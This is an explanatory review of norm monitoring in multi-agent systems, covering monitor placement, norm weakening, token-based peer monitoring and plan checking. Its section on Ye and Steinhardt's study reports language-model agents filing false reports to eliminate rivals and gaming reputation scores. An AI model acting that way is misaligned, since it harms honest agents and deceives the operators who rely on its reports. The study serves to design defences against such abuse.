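The example is a smart home with three norms. Users must not raise the thermostat setting, lower it, or open the window while the air conditioning is on. One device costs 5 units and reports all use of the thermostat and air conditioning. Another costs 1 unit and reports when someone opens or closes the window. The budget is 5 units.

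To compare sets of devices, Criado gives each one a coverage score. The score for a norm n with a set of devices S is the share of the norm's parts (the regulated action and the activation and expiration conditions) that S can reveal, and the value of S is the sum over all the norms:

v(S) = Σₙ cover(S, n)

| Devices | Cost | Raising norm | Lowering norm | Window norm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
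| Thermostat and air conditioning | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| Window | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both devices together exceed the budget, so the monitor chooses the first. Suppose a user then turns on the air conditioning, raises the temperature and opens the window. The monitor detects the temperature change but not the open window. With only the window device, it would have detected neither violation, because it would have detected the open window but not that the air conditioning was on.

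The score is an imperfect guide to what a monitor can detect. The thermostat device scores 2/3 for the window norm, but a monitor that cannot see the window will never detect a violation of that norm. Criado uses the score because it is quick to compute and has diminishing returns: adding a device to a small set of devices raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that includes the small one.

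Finding the best affordable set of devices is an NP-hard problem, and exact search soon becomes impractical as the number of devices grows. Criado therefore uses an algorithm called CELF, which builds two sets and keeps the one with the higher value. For the first, it repeatedly adds the affordable device that increases the value most, regardless of cost. For the second, it repeatedly adds the affordable device that increases the value most per unit of cost. Because returns diminish as devices are added, CELF is guaranteed to achieve at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible value, and it usually does much better. The guarantee applies to the coverage score, not the number of violations detected.

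Before the system starts, the monitor can also work out which norms it will be able to check with its devices. A norm is perfectly detectable if the devices record the regulated action and directly sense the conditions that start and end the norm. It is partially detectable if the monitor has to infer some of those conditions from the actions it observes. In random tests with 10 to 50 devices, a budget of 20% of the devices' total price made 30% of norms perfectly detectable and another 14% partially detectable. With a budget of 60%, the figures were 67% and 18%.

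Criado ran 1,000 simulations with random actions, norms, devices and prices to compare this method with three others:

- Buying the cheapest devices until the money ran out. The new method detected 7% to 16% more violations and fulfilments.
- Trying every affordable set and keeping the one that turned out best. This was feasible only in small cases, where the new method detected 89% as many.
- Predicting what the agents would do next and switching to different devices at every step. This detected 1% to 4% more than the new method, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the new method took 71% to 94% less time.

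The switching monitor did much worse on four standard planning problems, including logistics and intrusion detection, in which a single agent used a planner to reach its goals. On these problems, the new method detected 17% to 114% more than the switching monitor, and 7% to 12% more than buying the cheapest devices. The switching monitor did worse partly because the agent had many possible actions, which made the next one hard to predict, and partly because the monitor could not rule out that an agent had carried out an action while it was watching something else. With a device that stays in place and records every instance of an action, the monitor can tell when the action has not happened. If the device has not recorded anyone closing the window by the deadline, for example, the monitor can report that the obligation to close it has not been met.

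Even the planning problems used random norms, devices and prices, so the results are better evidence about which selection method to use than about how many violations a monitor would catch in a real home. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, also studies which monitors to deploy on a limited budget. Criado could not compare the two methods experimentally, partly because their method assumes that agents never act at the same time.

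### Adding monitors

An operator with more money can add monitors until their combined view is good enough. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when this succeeds. They call a complete history of the system a run, and describe a monitor m by the set m(r) of runs that it considers possible when the actual run is r. The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm. Combining two monitors leaves only the runs that both consider possible:

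(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. The car from the left can break these rules by entering while the other car is waiting, entering, or already on the stretch. The example has a separate monitor for each case. The three monitors together can detect every violation, though none of them can do so alone.

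The method requires each monitor to be correct, meaning that it never excludes the run that actually happened. Adding monitors narrows the set of possible runs but does not correct their mistakes. If a noisy camera wrongly excludes the actual run, the combined monitor excludes it too, whatever the other cameras show, and the remaining runs may all be violations.

Checking whether a given combination is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The analysis also leaves out the price of the monitors, which is often why the view is incomplete.

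### Weakening the norm

The remaining option is to enforce a norm that the existing monitor can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a road with a 60 mph limit and a camera that detects only whether a car is doing more than 70. In this simplified example, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera cannot distinguish a lawful 60 from an unlawful 70, but it can detect 80, so the best enforceable norm is "do not exceed 70".

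A weakened norm must never lead to a false accusation, so anything that violates it must also violate the original. Among the norms that meet this condition, the best one catches the most violations of the original. For a prohibition that starts under condition c, forbids φ and ends at d, Alechina and colleagues prove that the best approximation is

(c, φ, d) → (c⁻, φ⁻, d⁺)

Here X⁻ is the broadest condition the monitor can check that guarantees X, and X⁺ is the narrowest one that X guarantees. The new prohibition starts only when the old one has certainly started, covers only what the old one certainly forbade, and ends as soon as the old one might have ended. For an obligation the formula is (c⁻, φ⁺, d⁻), so the monitor counts an agent as compliant whenever it might have complied, and waits until the deadline has certainly passed. Computing these conditions can take exponential time.

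With this approach, some violations go undetected for as long as the monitor stays the same. Drivers can do 70 without being caught, and those who know about the weakened norm have a reason to. Alechina and colleagues nevertheless want agents to know which norms the system enforces, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. They also mention a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether the feedback is adequate, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text, so a lecturer could pass the check with unhelpful feedback.

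Criado and Such object that a norm sometimes cannot be weakened. For example, an online marketplace cannot change trading law to match what its sensors can detect, and it may also be unable to add monitors. Reconstruction requires no change to the norm or the sensors.

### When the monitor's model is wrong

However, reconstruction requires an accurate model of everything the agents can do. Suppose the office building has a corridor from d to f that is missing from the monitor's map. If robot 2 used it to reach f, which was empty, the monitor would still consider only a and e, and would report a violation that never happened.

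Other mistakes can have the same effect. Both monitors assume that actions always have their expected effects and that only the agents' actions change the environment. If a caretaker carried robot 3 from e to a, the monitor would conclude that the robot had driven there. If a camera misidentified robot 2 as robot 3, the monitor could report robot 3 for entering office a when it had gone to f. Criado's proof that the smart-home monitor never reports a false violation depends on these assumptions and on accurate observations.

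The assumptions are harder to meet in an open system, where the operator may not know everything a newcomer's program can do. Reconstruction also needs a list of the agents present, because the monitor compares the number of known actions with the number of agents to check whether it has seen everything. In the simulations, the monitor used the same action descriptions as the simulated agents, so the detection figures do not measure how often a faulty model would lead to false accusations.

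Alechina and colleagues guard against a similar danger by requiring a weakened norm to be safe in every environment that fits a stated set of background facts. They reject norms that rely on accidental features of one environment, because a single new action could make such a norm unfair. The case against robot 2 relies on office d having only two exits, which is an accidental feature of this kind.

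A designer can make reconstruction more cautious by adding possibilities to the model. For example, the model could allow for a robot's wheels slipping, so that it tries to move but stays where it is. The monitor could still conclude that robot 3 committed a violation, because a camera later recorded it leaving office a, but it could no longer conclude this about robot 2, which might never have left d. Adding possibilities protects agents from false accusations but reduces the number of violations the monitor can establish.

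Unreliable sensors similarly limit what a monitor can conclude. If a sensor can miss an event, the absence of a detection no longer proves that nothing happened. Criado shows that the monitor must then stop reporting unmet obligations and respected prohibitions, and can report only what follows from actions it has observed.

A monitor could also estimate the probability that a violation occurred during a gap in its observations. Criado objects that this requires data from earlier runs, which are often unavailable, and that the monitor might accuse an innocent agent or have to change its verdict when missing records turn up. These are strong objections to punishing an agent based on an estimate, but they matter less if the operator uses the estimate only to decide where to put the next camera.

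## Who does the monitoring when agents come and go?

A central monitor costs money to run, and the cost grows with the number of agents. Fines may not cover this cost in an open system, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under a new identity. The operator then cannot collect the fine, and the record of violations stays with the old identity.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that the agents monitor one another instead. Their scheme needs no fines, and the operator does not pay the monitors. Their example is a website where agents post content, with norms forbidding content such as copyrighted images and abusive comments, which could get the operator sued. Another agent therefore checks each post before it goes up, and the site discards any post that violates a norm.

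### Paying monitors in tokens

Checking takes effort, so agents need a reason to do it. In this scheme, an agent spends one token on each post, and tokens have no other use. It can earn more tokens by finding other agents' bad posts.

Suppose for now that agents only break the norms by accident, and let b be the probability that a post is bad. A monitor earns 1/b tokens for finding a bad post and nothing for checking a good one, so its average earnings per check are

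b × 1/b = 1 token

which is the price of a post. If b = 0.05, a monitor finds one bad post in every 20 it checks, on average, and earns 20 tokens for it. Luck matters a good deal. The chance of checking 20 posts and finding nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Agents volunteer to monitor while they hold fewer than k tokens, and the site picks one volunteer at random for each post. With k = 5, an agent with 4 tokens that finds a bad post goes up to 24 and stops volunteering until it is below 5 again. The best value of k depends on how many other agents volunteer. An agent that expects to be the only volunteer can safely wait until it has one token left, but an agent with many competitors should start earlier, because it may not be picked for some time.

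If the site itself collected the tokens and paid the rewards, the number in circulation would drift. A run of lucky finds would leave most agents with plenty of tokens, so nobody would volunteer to monitor, while a run of bad luck would leave many agents unable to afford to post. Alechina and colleagues keep the number constant by having the agents collect the tokens and pay the rewards. The agent that posts gives its token to another agent chosen at random, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens pays the reward. The agent that pays may not be the violator, but if every agent is equally likely to break a norm by accident, each pays as much in the long run as it would if violators paid for themselves.

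Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents, and they care enough about the future, there is a value of k at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount, ε, by departing from the rule while the others follow it. Game theorists call this an ε-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium a monitor checks every post, so no accidental violation gets through.

The result assumes that a monitor that checks a bad post always notices the violation and can then produce evidence that others can verify in almost no time. There is also a second equilibrium in which nobody volunteers and every post goes up unchecked. To avoid it, the operator can announce the value of k and ask agents to use it, since no agent gains by refusing once enough others comply.

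Newcomers start with no tokens, which removes the advantage of leaving and returning under another name. If they received five tokens each, an agent could post five times without monitoring anything, then leave and return for five more. With none, it has to monitor or wait until it happens to receive another agent's posting token.

### Why deliberate violations cannot all be caught

Now suppose that agents can choose what to post. A good post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and a bad post is worth κ, which is greater than 1, if it goes up. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can then have perfect enforcement:

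1. Suppose that monitors catch every bad post. A bad post is then worth 0 and a good one is worth 1, so no agent submits a bad post.
2. If there are no bad posts, monitors never find any and never earn tokens. Checking still costs them effort, so they stop.
3. If nobody checks, a bad post goes up and is worth κ. Agents therefore start submitting bad posts, and nobody catches them, which contradicts the first step.

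*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier version of the proof, which also covers agents that volunteer and then report that a post is fine without reading it. Both versions depend on paying monitors only for the violations they find.

The site can still keep violations rare by checking a fixed share of posts. Let c be the probability of a check. A bad post escapes with probability 1 − c, so on average it is worth (1 − c)κ. This equals the value of a good post when

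(1 − c)κ = 1, or c = 1 − 1/κ

If κ = 4, the site should check three posts out of four. A bad post then has a one in four chance of earning 4, for an average of 1, so an agent gains nothing by choosing it over a good post. The site has to wait until it receives a post before deciding whether to check it, since otherwise agents would submit bad posts whenever they knew no check was coming.

Monitors will keep checking only if there is something to find. The designer therefore chooses a small rate of bad submissions to tolerate, β\*, and sets the reward at 1/β\* tokens. If β\* is 0.05, the reward is again 20. The site tracks the share of submissions that turn out to be bad, β, and checks with probability 1 − β\*/(βκ). The table shows the effect when κ = 4.

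| Share of submissions found to be bad | Probability of a check | Average value of a bad post | Agents' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50% | 2 | Submit more bad posts |
| 5% | 75% | 1 | Indifferent |
| 10% | 87.5% | 0.5 | Submit fewer bad posts |

The rate of bad submissions therefore tends back towards 5%. Only a quarter of those go unchecked, so bad posts that reach the website make up 1.25% of submissions. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that it is perverse for the site to need a steady supply of violations. The designer can make β\* as small as they like, but a smaller β\* requires a larger reward. A rate of one in a thousand would require a reward of 1,000 tokens, which monitors would almost never receive.

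Setting the checking rate also requires knowing κ. If some agent gained 10 from a bad post and the site checked 75% of posts, a bad post would be worth 2.5 to that agent on average, so the agent would never submit a good one. The basic model assumes every agent gains the same amount, but Alechina and colleagues say the analysis extends to agents of different types.

Monitoring is not always worth the effort. Suppose each check reduces the monitor's utility by a tenth of the value of a good post. With accidental violations at b = 0.05, monitoring makes the site and its agents better off overall only if the harm to the site from each violation is more than three times the value of a good post. For deliberate violations with κ = 4, the threshold is just over three times that value.

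### Simulations and collusion

The proofs apply to very large systems, so Alechina and colleagues used simulations to find out how large a system has to be. They gave the system two tokens per agent and set k = 5 and b = 0.2, so that a find earned 5 tokens. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the actual and predicted distributions of tokens, that is, the fractions of agents holding 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on. With 1,000 agents or more, the distance stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05, which they think may still be tolerable. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the system came close to the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

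A stable distribution ensures that some agents are always short of tokens and willing to monitor. But the simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold rule, so the simulations do not test whether independently built agents would adopt it.

The researchers also tried collecting a reward as single tokens from several agents instead of all from one. This left more agents with no tokens but prevented sudden large losses. The variant seems better suited to rare violations. If b = 0.05 and there are two tokens per agent, at most a tenth of the agents can hold the 20 tokens needed to pay a reward alone, and in practice far fewer would.

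Agents might also collude by agreeing to approve one another's bad posts. Because the site picks monitors at random, if m of the n agents collude, a colluder's post goes to one of its partners with a probability of about (m − 1)/n. For 11 colluders among 1,000 agents, this is 1%, and the site can compensate by checking slightly more often. For 101 colluders it is 10%, which is too high if the tolerable rate of bad submissions is 5%. In that case, the site can send each post to several monitors and publish it only if all of them approve. With three monitors, the chance that all three are colluders falls to about 0.1%.

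Agents could also post something bad on purpose so that a partner could find it and collect the reward. Random selection defeats this too, because the group is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. Members cannot lend one another tokens either, because all agents keep public accounts and the scheme has no procedure for loans.

These arguments assume that colluders want to gain something. In the basic version, an agent that only wants to cause damage can shut down the whole system by lying about a balance, because the system halts if agents disagree about anyone's balance. Alechina and colleagues suggest using Byzantine agreement, a family of methods that let computers reach a common decision even when some of them lie.

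The scheme covers only norms that forbid a single action or its result. It would not work for a courier's duty to deliver within 24 hours, because a courier who fails to act submits nothing for a monitor to check.

### When a violation is a matter of judgement

It is easy to prove that an image was copied, but whether an encyclopedia article is balanced is a matter of opinion. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) adapts the tokens to communities such as Wikipedia, where members broadly share the same standards but can disagree about borderline cases. A monitor cannot produce conclusive evidence there, so a randomly chosen committee votes, and the site accepts a contribution if more than half the committee finds it acceptable.

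The scheme has no other information to base payments on, so it pays each monitor according to whether that monitor agrees with the majority, a technique known as peer prediction. The table gives the payments for b = 0.05 and a committee of ten whose members each misjudge 10% of contributions.

| Monitor's vote | Committee agrees | Committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | Loses 1 token |
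| Unacceptable | Gains just under 19 tokens | Loses 1 token |

A monitor that votes "acceptable" without reading can never gain tokens and sometimes loses them. A monitor that always votes "unacceptable" gains almost 19 tokens about one time in 20 and loses one token the rest of the time, so on average it loses slightly. A monitor that reads the contribution and votes honestly gains about 0.75 tokens on average, even though it misjudges one contribution in ten.

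With this committee, fewer than one bad contribution in 2,000 gets through. Alechina and colleagues give the same limit for good contributions wrongly rejected, but a five–five tie counts as a rejection, which raises that rate to about one in 600. They also suggest starting with five monitors and calling in five more only if fewer than four of the first five agree, which reduces the average to less than 5.5 monitors.

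Committees change the result for deliberate violations. Agents sometimes submit bad posts that they believe are good, so monitors always have violations to find, and the site does not have to leave any posts unchecked. Suppose agents judge their own posts correctly 95% of the time and the committee almost never errs. Their best choice is then to submit what they believe is good, as long as κ is below about 19. However, the designer can no longer make the error rate as low as they like, because a larger committee takes more effort. If each check takes effort worth a tenth of a post's value, ten monitors use up the post's whole value.

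Another weakness is that every monitor voting "acceptable" every time is also an equilibrium, and Alechina and colleagues rely on most members wanting the standards upheld. The submitter pays the monitors who vote to reject, so a contribution that all ten reject would cost about 190 tokens. Monitors can also fall into debt through a run of unpopular votes, and one that owes enough has a reason to leave and return under a new name. Alechina and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare, since honest monitors gain tokens on average.

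### Language-model agents that report one another

In all these proofs, agents calculate what is best for them and act on it. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what language-model agents actually do when they can report one another. They built three simulated environments:

- **Marketing:** 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
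- **Chatbots:** 16, 32 or 64 agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishery:** Between 4 and 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. The stock regrows, but it collapses if they take too many. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Some of the bad agents were language models further trained on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The others had prompts telling them to win at all costs, and some versions also included a hint or an explicit instruction to use reports to eliminate rivals. All agents were told the norms and could report any number of others in each round, giving a reason. Under the first rule tested, a single report removed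 its target for the rest of the simulation.

The agents trained on harmful data broke the norms more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports were also false, meaning they accused agents that a separate model had not found in violation. Some explained why in their written reasoning, including a marketing agent that planned to report sellers of similar products to reduce competition. In the chatbot environment, the instructions had asked every agent to consider both its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent, which may have encouraged agents to link the two.

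In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offenders. A marketing agent, by contrast, benefits from the removal of any competitor, whether or not that competitor has broken a norm.

As a result, the rule of removing an agent on the first report failed badly. With the specially trained agents, the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments. In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs accused others so indiscriminately that the rule removed most of the population within three rounds.

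The number of competitors made little difference to the rate of false reports. But in the marketing environment, doubling the harmful training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports. The pattern was much the same with a second language model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The count of false reports is approximate. When checked against a stronger model, the model that labelled violations missed 20% to 24% of the agents that had broken a norm, so some of the reports counted as false may have been justified.

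### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. Under the simplest, called Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. An agent that files a false report is not penalised, so it can file another in the next round. The Backfire rule removes the reporter if the check finds no violation. This deters abuse, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistaken report.

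The other two rules keep a reliability score for each reporter. Under RepVote, an agent whose reports have been confirmed v times and rejected f times has the score

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the small model checks that agent only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. If that report is rejected, the reporter's score falls to 1/2, and its next report needs support from another agent to trigger a check.

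An agent can get around RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. As long as it files two true reports for each false one, its score stays at 2/3 or above. EscRepVote prevents this by making each further false report more expensive:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

Under EscRepVote, one false report lowers a new agent's score to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. To keep its score at 2/3 or above, an agent can file at most 5 false reports out of 100, compared with 33 under RepVote.

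Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by measuring, round by round, the share of norm-breaking agents each rule removed against the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake. They summarised this in a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table shows the scores for bad agents with harmful training and for those explicitly told to use reports as a weapon.

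| Rule | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on first report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
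| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire was best against agents that filed false reports constantly, because each false report was a chance to remove them. It did worse than random removal against the specially trained agents in the chatbot environment. EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent tested, so it is the safer choice for an operator who does not know what kind of agents will join. When the same share of norm-breakers was removed, the best rule wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as removing agents on the first report did. EscRepVote also used less computation for checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because it ignores many reports from unreliable agents.

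Small differences in the table may be due to chance. EscRepVote scored 2.76 against the trained agents in the marketing environment over eight random seeds, but 3.40 in a separate test of the same setting over four.

### Evidence and accusations

Agents are expected to monitor one another honestly under the token scheme, but agents in the simulations used reports to attack their rivals. The results differ mainly because the token scheme requires a monitor to show evidence that anyone can verify at once, so a false claim earns nothing. In the simulations, an agent was removed on the first report, even though nobody had verified it.

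The results for Checked support this explanation. Verification alone improved the score in 11 of the 12 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. Verification did not solve the problem, because the small model makes mistakes. Its only input is what the accused agent did and what the reporter alleges. Someone can compare a copied image with the original, but the text of an advertisement may not reveal whether the product works as advertised.

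Accusers also have different motives in the two cases. In the token scheme, the site assigns monitors at random, and a monitor gains only tokens from a rejection. The marketing agents chose their own targets, and each removal left more votes for the remaining agents. Monitors in a token scheme among direct competitors would have some of the same motive to accuse rivals, and the scheme would depend more on the evidence being easy to verify.

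The token scheme uses committees in place of conclusive evidence, but this requires a mostly honest population. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half the agents were bad. A committee of ten drawn at random from such a population would have at least five bad members more than 60% of the time, and five votes are enough to reject a contribution.

### Returning under another name

Ye and Steinhardt's agents could not come back once a rule had removed them. In an open system, they could. An agent whose reliability score had fallen to 1/6 could also return under a new name, which would restore its score to 2/3 and let it trigger a check with a single report. The operator could give newcomers a lower score, just as the token scheme gives them no tokens, but honest newcomers would then have less influence too. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*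 (2026), Friedman and Resnick found that distrusting newcomers is inefficient but unavoidable unless each participant gets a free pseudonym that it cannot replace.

An agent can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Starting newcomers with no tokens does not prevent this. An agent with 101 of the 1,000 names in a system is as likely to check its own posts as a group of 101 colluders is to check theirs, and each extra name gives it another chance to receive the tokens that other agents pay for posting. Such numbers are realistic, since security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

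Ratings are also cheap to manipulate. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where AI agents can rate one another. Registries based on it have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median cost of submitting a rating at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another blockchain, BNB Chain.

One remedy is to verify that each name belongs to a different person, but one person can run any number of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for proving that someone is a unique human do not work for programs, which their owners can copy at almost no cost. It suggests other ways to tell agents apart, such as requiring a deposit for each one.

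Participants can also each judge others from their own position. Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation system can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all participants symmetrically, but that some asymmetric systems can. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by following chains of past payments from a network that the buyer already trusts. An attacker can create any number of fake customers, but they do not help unless payments connect them to that network. The tests used records of 66 million payments by AI agents and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard system that recommends sellers by similarity. An operator could weigh reports of violations in the same way, though a new agent with no payment history would again have little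 influence.

An agent's reputation can mislead even when its identity is permanent. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that established reputation systems do not account for changes to an agent's code. An owner can build up a good record with one program and then run a different one under the same name.

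## How does an agent test its own plan against norms before acting?

An agent checking its own plan needs a model of how each action will change its surroundings and which norms will then apply. Looking further ahead lets it notice a violation earlier, but a longer prediction takes more computing time and is more likely to be wrong.

Hübner, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, use the example of an agent that crosses a grid by always moving to the free square nearest its destination. On the way, it discovers that some squares belong to a limited traffic zone, which it must not enter at certain times. Its developer could reprogram it to treat those squares as obstacles, but the developer of an agent for an open system doesn't know in advance which norms the agent will meet. The agent could learn from sanctions, but only by breaking the norm first. If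 it instead checked each move just before making it, it might travel to the edge of the zone before finding that it can't go on.

Hübner and colleagues classify norm-aware agents by whether they check their next action, their next plan, or everything they will do to reach a goal.

### Checking the next action

Most earlier work falls into the first group, including two early designs called BOID and NoA.

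*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) represents an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID) as four sets of if–then rules, and the designer chooses which set takes priority. Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference, believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight, is obliged not to spend too much, and wants a good hotel. If obligations come before desires, the agent first accepts the spending limit. Its beliefs then imply a cheap hotel, so it gives up the good one. If desires come first, it chooses the good hotel.

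After applying each rule, the agent goes back to its beliefs and works out what follows, so it can foresee obligations that a decision would create. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from earlier research, Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he must also tell Bob. This duty arises only once he makes that decision, but it could affect what he decides, because people will think him unreliable if he doesn't tell Bob. BOID therefore works out the full consequences of each option before choosing one.

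However, a BOID agent chooses its intentions before it plans how to carry them out. A separate component turns the intentions into actions, and the agent doesn't check those actions against its obligations. It could adopt the harmless intention of going to the station and then plan a route through the traffic zone.

In *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003), obligations give the agent a reason to act, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow certain activities. The agent takes on a set of norms when it adopts a role in an organisation (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2006, *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning*). NoA selects among plans, but Hübner and colleagues point out that these correspond to single actions in their own scheme. NoA also has its own programming language. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012), in *Nu-BDI*, object that it can't accommodate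 different kinds of agents, which is a serious drawback in an open system.

An agent that checks only its next action can avoid a forbidden step, but it can't tell whether it will meet an obligation, because a later action might still fulfil it.

### Checking a whole plan

Nu-BDI, an extension of the standard BDI agent by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, checks a plan against its norms just before adopting it. Their example is a response to flooding. When the water in a high-risk area X reaches a medium level, the plan is to isolate X, evacuate everyone there to another area Y, and reroute traffic. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area.

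For each plan in its library, the agent finds the norms that cover each step and attaches the conditions under which the step would comply. For example, if areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the evacuation step gets the conditions Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6. The agent then combines the conditions from all the steps into one condition for the whole plan. If it considers the plan with Y = 3, it can tell before isolating anything that the second step would break a norm, and it can try Y = 4 instead. Some earlier methods would have suppressed the whole plan.

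The work grows in proportion to the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of norms in force. A library of 50 plans with up to 10 steps each, under 20 norms, needs at most 10,000 comparisons.

A plan can also bring a norm into force partway through. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, gives the example of a plan to isolate area 1 and then evacuate people from it to neighbouring area 2, which the isolation makes unsafe. An agent that checked the plan only against the norms in force at the start would find nothing wrong with it. The 2015 version of nu-BDI, described in the paper, works out what the agent will believe after each action, which reveals that isolating area 1 activates a prohibition that the evacuation would violate. Evacuating people to area 3 instead avoids the problem.

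Looking at the whole plan also lets the agent test obligations. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues compare four short plans under one prohibition and one obligation. One plan breaks both norms, two break one norm each, and the fourth complies with both, so a compliant agent should choose the fourth. Their predictions assume that every action succeeds, because existing BDI platforms have no model of what happens when an action fails.

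How far ahead an agent can check depends on how long its plans are. In the traffic example, each plan is a single move, after which the agent adopts the same goal again and picks another plan. Checking the whole plan would therefore reveal only the next square. Many BDI developers write short plans like these so that the agent can choose the next one based on current conditions.

### Checking everything a goal will lead to

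The simplest way to look further is to compare the norm with the goal. An earlier design called NBDI does this, but it misses violations on the way to the goal. If a norm forbids being at position (10, 20) and the goal is to be at (40, 50), NBDI finds no conflict, even if the agent's route goes through (10, 20).

Hübner and colleagues instead have the agent simulate all the plans it will use to reach the goal before it commits to the goal. They found no earlier agent that did this, although the 2015 version of nu-BDI comes close, since its predictions include any subplans that a plan calls. Their agent uses four functions:

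- **e(s, a)** is the state of the environment after the agent takes action a in state s.
- **π(s)** is the list of the agent's options in state s, in order of preference.
- **ρ(p, s)** is the new normative state when the old one was p and the environment has reached state s.
- **v(p)** is true if normative state p contains a violation.

If π(s)[1] is the agent's first choice in state s, each simulated move gives

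s′ = e(s, π(s)[1]) and p′ = ρ(p, s′)

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The agent receives a goal g. It derives π from its plan library and reads the current environment state and normative state.
2. It copies itself, the environment model and the norm engine (the software that applies the norms) into a simulator.
3. In the simulator, the copy takes its first choice, and the functions e and ρ give the new states.
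4. If there is a violation, the simulation stops and returns an empty history. If the copy has reached g, the simulation returns the full history. Otherwise, the copy makes another move.
5. If the simulation succeeded, the agent commits to the goal and behaves as it normally would.
6. If the simulation ended in a violation, the agent searches its other options for ways to reach g without one. It records each solution as a list of choices, so ⟨2, 1, 1⟩ means "take the second option, then the first option twice".
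7. The agent adopts the solution whose numbers have the smallest sum, because this departs least from the developer's preferences. If there is no solution, it drops the goal.

The copy behaves like the original except that it doesn't run its own simulations. The agent tests for a violation before it tests for success, so it rejects a goal if reaching it would itself break a norm.

The published simulation stops only at a violation or at the goal, so it would run forever if the agent's first choices led it in a circle without violating a norm. An earlier version, described in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by stopping when a state repeats. That test would need care here, because an agent waiting for a norm to expire stays in the same place while the time changes.

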